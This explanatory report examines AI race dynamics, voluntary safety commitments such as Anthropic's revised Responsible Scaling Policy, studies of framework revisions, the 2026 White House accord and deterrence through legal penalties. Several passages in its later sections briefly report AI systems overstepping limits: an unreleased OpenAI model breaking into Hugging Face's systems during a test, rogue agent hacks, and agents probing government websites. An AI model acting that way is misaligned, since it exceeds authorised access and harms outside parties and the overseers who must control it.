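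In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe developers usually do well. Han and colleagues found conditions in which more risk-taking would improve social welfare, but they measured welfare by the developers' own average payoffs, so this is a weak argument for tolerating risks to the public. They also tried spreading the setback among all the racers, which still left out people outside the race and did not change the results for short races.

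In both models, more rivals usually make a race more dangerous. Whether information also makes it more dangerous depends on what companies learn and whether they can respond to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about capability and choose their safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and stop at any time but cannot restart. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does, much like the firms in the example when *r* is 0.4. The race ends at a predictable point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out slowly enough, both may continue until there is a disaster.

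Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. In a version of the model where stopping together is always best, firms with little trust race to disaster, firms with moderate trust may stop at once or race, and firms with high trust almost always stop. Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

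In a later model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms always race if the danger is low, may race or hold back if it is moderate, and hold back if it is high. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. To reassure a rival, an AI company would therefore have to reveal something about the AI models it uses internally as well as those it sells.

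The pessimistic view is that fear of disaster won't restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race to deploy first, however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is partly about whether a company believes its own restraint would make any difference. If it expects the same disaster whoever deploys first, the disaster doesn't affect its choice. These models can't show what AI companies believe, and nobody has measured the value of *r* for a real company.

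### What happened when people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of this theory with their online race, in which paired strangers chose between Safe moves and faster but riskier Unsafe ones. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a further 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

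Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for that version of the game (10%, 60% or 90%).

The preregistered prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful clearly failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In a 10% version that the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. This is some evidence that risk matters, but the three versions ran on different dates and attracted different people. South Africans, for instance, made up 23% of the players in the 60% version and 69% in the 10% version.

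The scoring may help explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round game, the expected length, against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes a single Unsafe move wins the race. Because the risk depends on the share of Unsafe moves, that player earns about 103 units on average when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. A player could therefore gain a lot from a single Unsafe move at either level. Companies may sometimes face similar rewards, but skipping even one test could mean missing a fatal flaw.

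The exploratory finding that players tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own comes from the main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607 on a log-odds scale, which converts to an odds ratio of about 1.8. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe move would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just moved Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

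The link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe is weaker. It appeared when both players had just moved Safe, but for players whose own last move was Unsafe, the estimated link ran in the opposite direction. The evidence for an effect of the opponent's move is stronger but not conclusive. In the researchers' pre-planned statistical model, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and these differences may explain part of the apparent copying. Pairing people with a computer that moved at random would better test whether one player's choice causes the other's.

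A game between strangers can show that people will match a rival's recklessness even when they aren't unusually reckless or under pressure from investors, but not how strong this tendency is in companies. A company's decisions involve engineers, lawyers and executives who may disagree, and the company has a reputation to protect after the race is over. The players had only one rival, could not negotiate, and put nobody else in danger. They also saw every move their opponent made, while AI companies don't see everything their rivals do.

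### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing the development and deployment of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic explained the decision in writing and gave competition as a main reason.

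Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

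Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for replacing its old policy. That policy required stricter safeguards once a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds, but the company wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also blamed slow government action, and said that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build alone.

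The new policy retains some promises that do not depend on what rivals do, including one to maintain Anthropic's existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
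|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
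| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is one that a firm in the middle range of the two-firm example would want to make. But it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of this, so one careless or secretive rival is enough to suspend it. The commitment to delay when in the lead applies when the company has the least to lose by waiting. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, although the race models suggest that firms are most tempted to cut corners in that situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It kept the appendix in the July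 2026 version of the policy.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, makes the main case against the change. They argue that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have cost the company money, and it might have moved others to act. A published report that admits a high risk while defending the release would not have the same effect. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

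Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more favourably than they had at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy, from its second version on, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks dropping them openly is more honest than silently breaking them later.

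The case has an important limit as evidence about race dynamics. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected competitors to do. Such expectations are enough to drive a race in theory, but a company that simply found its promise too expensive could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

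Anthropic is not the only developer that takes account of its rivals. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together by doing this. Suppose each new release adds 10% to the risk from models already on the market. After ten releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times the original level, although every company could truthfully say that it had added only a little. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, so they give a rival little of the assurance it needs.

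### Safety as a selling point, and talks between rivals

Competition can also make companies more careful, if customers or regulators reward the safer product. In the two-firm example with *r* at 0.2, a firm that cuts its testing wins 75% of the time against a careful rival. If enough customers insisted on well-tested models to bring that figure below 62.5%, a firm would no longer gain by cutting its testing when its rival was careful. Below 60%, it would not gain whether or not its rival was careful. Both thresholds are above 50%, so customers would not have to prefer the careful firm overall.

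Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and there is some evidence for it. The company points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some developers have since added filters like its own against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have such frameworks. Imitation probably explains part of this, but governments were also pressing companies to act, notably at a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. Copying a competitor's framework also costs a company much less than copying its decision to postpone a launch.

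Rivals can also talk to each other, and they did so publicly at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. There, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By their leaders' accounts, both firms have the preferences of players in an assurance game.

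In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for AI, like the one American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the proposal led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, suggested in September that the leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models.

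A series of incidents involving rogue AI agents prompted an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and both also paused some training. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The incidents are another plausible cause, since a company whose agents are misbehaving has its own reasons to stop and investigate. Either way, the pauses are evidence that a frontier developer can stop training for a while without a treaty.

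Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had all endorsed a potential pause in development by mid-September. But endorsing a pause requires little of a company, and one that did not want a pause could safely endorse it if it expected the talks to fail. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees is more substantial because it would let rivals learn about models that a company has built but not released. Fudenberg and Koh's later model suggests that rivals need this information.

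Finding evaluators whom everybody trusts may be difficult. Anthropic has suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but Olson notes that critics object to the financial and personal ties between the two. Investors and White House officials also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would preserve their lead. The theory in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly answers this suspicion, because it has the leader wait while the firm behind it catches up. An agreement that stopped every company at the same moment would be simpler to check, but it would preserve the leaders' advantage over the other participants, which is what the leaders are suspected of wanting. Chinese developers, which make most of the best open models, are unlikely to join a voluntary pause and could catch up during one.

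The other obstacle critics raise is money. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Investors who have paid such prices will expect better models soon. In the two-firm example, however, a bigger prize does not change the firms' choices on its own, because every payoff is a multiple of *B*. A bigger prize matters if being caught carries a fixed cost, such as a fine, because any fixed cost is small relative to a large enough prize.

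A standards body might provide enough assurance if the companies prefer to match each other. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by cutting its testing even if it knew its rivals were careful, so the body would also need the power to penalise a member or block a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a flaw but cannot change what a company does unless someone requires the company to fix it.

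## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make or keep. AI companies have made many since 2023, some to governments and some in their own safety frameworks. A company that breaks a commitment usually pays no fine, so whether it keeps one depends largely on why it made the commitment and whether anyone would notice a breach.

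### Why companies promise more than the law requires

One motive for voluntary commitments is to head off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so an industry can sometimes prevent one by improving just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. They also found that American factories cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. A company with this motive can be expected to keep its promise while a law looks likely and lose interest when the threat fades.

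Companies may also be protecting a reputation they share. After an accident at one nuclear reactor, people fear all of them, so each operator wants the others to be careful. But each would rather leave the expense of safety to the others, because it benefits from the industry's good name either way. Companies in this position will probably agree readily to common standards, but keep to them only if they can monitor each other.

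A promise can also signal quality. Customers can't see how thoroughly a company tests its models, so a careful company may promise something that a careless one would find hard to copy. If nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, copying is easy and careless companies will sign too. They may be especially keen to, since they gain the most from looking careful.

Finally, a company may want to bind itself because its executives expect to be tempted later or want a rival to trust them. Such a company should word its promise precisely and let an outsider judge whether it has complied, since a promise it can reinterpret or rewrite does not bind it very tightly.

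For a company that considers only money, the decision to keep a promise comes down to

*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that others discover a breach, *L* what the company would then lose, and *c* the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose that signing a pledge earns a company $20 million in goodwill, and keeping it costs $10 million. If the only punishment for a breach is losing the goodwill, the company will keep its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. At a 10% chance, a breach would have to cost it more than $100 million. Two older industries show what can happen when discovery is unlikely and when it is close to certain.

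### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for American chemical companies, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. All its members had to join. They promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, and reported their own progress to the association. In the early years the association required no outside inspections, published no results for individual companies and expelled nobody for falling short.

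King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 companies, reported to the American government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could still truthfully report progress.

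Members and non-members differed in other ways, which might explain part of this result. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in a companion study, they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while a neighbour may never notice a slow leak. If so, a weak programme can still help with dangers that companies already have good reasons to avoid.

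### How nuclear operators inspected each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO sent teams, including staff from other companies, to observe work at each plant and grade the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public but showed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew its grade. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account.

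INPO could also rely on a government regulator with the power to close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote to the board of the company that ran the plant and blamed senior executives. The company's chairman and president left soon afterwards.

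Responsible Care had no inspectors who visited every member, no grades that rivals could compare, and no insurer or regulator ready to act on a bad grade. INPO had all three, which raised both the chance of discovery, *q*, and the loss that followed, *L*.

The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, but the regulator was tightening its own rules over the same period. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. INPO's inspectors could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

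INPO also had an easier job than a similar body for AI would have. Most electricity companies at the time had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew about safety. Like reactor operators, frontier developers are few, but they compete fiercely and guard their methods.

### What companies did after their 2023 promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, covering matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but neither they nor the government set up any way to monitor progress.

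Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched for evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

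OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average for this was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but eight of the 16 made no models that generate either and could get the points without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

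As with other scorecards, the biggest limitation is that these scores cover only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Wang and colleagues argue that some companies could safely disclose more, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators.

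The scores also have no baseline, so they can't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI may have been doing many of these things before it signed, and every company published its models' capabilities, which is good advertising.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the worse performers were more likely to join. The Forum members' higher average may mean that the association helps them, but they are also among the richest companies and can afford to publish more. Some of the commitments made little sense for a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

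These results don't show what happens when the threat of regulation fades. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, a month before a new administration rescinded the executive order on AI that its predecessor had issued alongside the commitments. That is when a company that had signed to head off a law would have had most reason to lose interest.

### How promises change over time

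Safety frameworks provide a longer record, because companies keep revising them. They are often loosely worded initially. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods already adopted in the industry. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Companies that mainly wanted to bind themselves would probably have written stricter frameworks.

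Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 individual commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected how the commitment would bind the company, for example by replacing "must" with "may" or dropping a numerical threshold. Zhu then checked whether a reader would have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

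Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 commitments that companies added lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes, but a company can add several minor promises while dropping an important one.

For eight of the revisions, the company had published an account that Zhu could compare with the text. These accounts did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64%. In about half of those 252 cases, the account at least mentioned the kind of commitment involved. Under a more lenient standard that accepts such mentions, the share falls to 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

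| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
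| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Google DeepMind once set a danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the numbers while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI promised in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. Version 2 made outside evaluation optional, and OpenAI's 12-item list of changes did not mention this.

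The companies' accounts left out 70% of the weakened commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. Some of the gaps may be innocent, because people who summarise a revision describe its broad themes and overlook details, but that would not explain why they leave out weakened commitments more often. Zhu thinks the pattern fits an organisation that shows its rules to outsiders but says less about loosening them, though Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to deceive. The people who write the summaries may just be proud of the new parts.

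The main reason for caution about the exact percentages is that language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass and Zhu reviewed a large share of its decisions, but no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them. On the same sample, the share of changes that were weakenings was 77% and 78% in the two models' coding and 85% in Zhu's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

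Weakening a commitment does not always make a company less safe. One of Anthropic's complaints about its old thresholds was that nobody could apply them, and a rule like that protects very little. But outsiders need to know about a change before they can judge whether it was reasonable. Anthropic has marked every edit in five of its seven revisions, but not in version 3, the largest.

### What the AI Safety Index adds

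The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades a wider range of behaviour, including testing, harm from existing products and openness. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that the top four companies had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

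OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments but only a C on the Index because the two assessments used very different tests. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate published evidence that a company had taken a promised step, while the Index reviewers judged whether the company's precautions were good enough. The reviewers think no company has an adequate plan for keeping control of much more capable AI.

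Other experts might have graded less harshly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add safeguards. These points do little to weaken the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the documents.

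The institute hopes that bad grades will embarrass companies into improving. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited growing participation as a sign that they cared. But filling in a survey is a small step, and the institute has an interest in believing that its index works.

### Companies that improved, and OpenAI's pause

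Some companies strengthened their commitments. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index, and Zhu found that its 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more than it weakened. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 also strengthened more than it weakened. New legal duties to publish frameworks may partly explain these changes, so the changes aren't clear evidence that companies improve without pressure.

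OpenAI's decision to pause training in the summer of 2026 is a more interesting case because the company gave something up. Reports linked the pause to the company's safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them.

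On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical level of cyber capability. It paused only the Astra activities that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

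The larger pause had another cause. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model undergoing a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

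OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

It is only partly accurate to say that OpenAI paused under its own framework. The company went further than the framework required by acting before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold and by including other models in the pause. But it never stopped all work on Astra. That may still have complied, since the framework requires a halt only until the company has *specified* suitable safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether those controls were enough.

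刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some commenters described OpenAI's training pause as marketing. One wondered whether other companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI had some reason to want an excuse, because its growth had disappointed investors, but the same pressure made a real delay more costly. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. It also estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

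In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. In mid-August it was still arguing that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had become the second leading developer to disclose a temporary pause in some training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic therefore did much the same thing as OpenAI within weeks, even though only OpenAI still had a rule about halting. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the written promise, although OpenAI's framework may have helped by giving its staff a threshold to test for and a reason to report the result.

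OpenAI later paused training again after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the second pause in three months. The company is also rewriting the framework now that its models are approaching the framework's limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the new version will extend its safeguards across training and release. Comparing the two versions would show whether the new one keeps the requirement to halt.

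### The White House accord of September 2026

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed new commitments with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give the staff in charge of this work enough power to do it, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent committee of its board review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it a start.

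The original text had no deadlines. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a government task force on AI adopted its charter in October. The task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies at a meeting in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table below compares these deadlines with the weaknesses of earlier pledges.

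| Weakness of earlier pledges | What the six companies agreed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A date for the auditor to finish |
| Vague promises | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 | A common standard for all six companies |
| Nobody clearly responsible | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January | A firm promise that the committee will meet |
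| No penalty for a breach | Nothing | Any fine, expulsion or other sanction |
| Unannounced changes | Nothing | A duty to list every change to a commitment |

The auditors are the most important improvement on 2023, because they could see what companies don't publish. With access to a company's security team, an auditor could find out whether a zero from Wang and colleagues meant weak protection or secrecy. How much this raises the chance of discovering a breach depends on how independent the auditors are and who reads their reports. The list of deadlines includes no requirement to publish the findings or show them to rivals.

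Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among polluting factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a randomised experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The state could enforce the emissions limit, however, so more truthful audits may not change companies' behaviour under a voluntary agreement.

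The accord therefore goes further than Responsible Care did in its early years, but it lacks most of what made INPO effective. INPO inspected every operator in its industry, and an insurer and a regulator took its grades seriously. The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, or any Chinese developer. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for responsible development published in December.

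By February 2027, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named an auditor and published a timetable. They will find it harder to judge the minimum standards. A company that expects to be audited against a standard it can write itself has a reason to set that standard low.

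## Legal duties, inspections and penalties

Companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments under the White House accord, but they can be penalized for violating several AI laws. The European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Regulators have had little time to enforce any of these laws, so the best evidence on whether legal duties change what companies do comes from workplace safety and from a New York City law on hiring software.

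### When a fine is worth avoiding

Deterrence means preventing a breach by making the expected penalty larger than the gain. A company that only weighs costs will comply with a rule if

*c* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *R* whatever else the company would lose, such as customers or a lawsuit. This is the condition for keeping a voluntary promise, with a fine added to the loss.

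New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the fine alone justifies spending up to $500,000 on compliance. The fine is trivial for the biggest developers, since OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

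Other losses can exceed the fine. If a breach would also cost the company $40 million in cancelled contracts, at the same 50% chance it would be worth spending up to $20.5 million to comply.

The chance of being caught varies widely between duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, so a company that fails to publish one is almost certain to be caught. Few outsiders could tell whether it ran every test that the framework describes. If the chance of being caught skipping a test is 5%, a $1 million fine justifies spending only $50,000 on the test, and a $10 million round of testing would be worth the money only if the fine and other losses came to more than $200 million. If a law sets the same maximum fine for both duties, companies will therefore tend to publish frameworks more reliably than they run the tests.

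The formula also leaves out reasons for obeying the law that have nothing to do with cost. *What Deters Crime?*, a study of individuals in several countries, compares legal penalties with social ones, such as other people's disapproval, and internal ones, such as guilt. For example, a lawyer may refuse to sign a company's false report to a regulator even if the chance of discovery is very small.

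Executives may also accept an expensive rule more readily if they think it is fair, especially if their rivals have to follow it too. Some companies want clear rules. A manager willing to spend money on safety may not know how much is enough, and a precise legal duty gives the safety team a requirement to cite when a product team wants to launch. Nobody has measured how much these motives matter at frontier developers. They probably depend partly on enforcement, because executives who obey a rule while their competitors ignore it may start to feel foolish.

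### Inspections, penalties and advice in other industries

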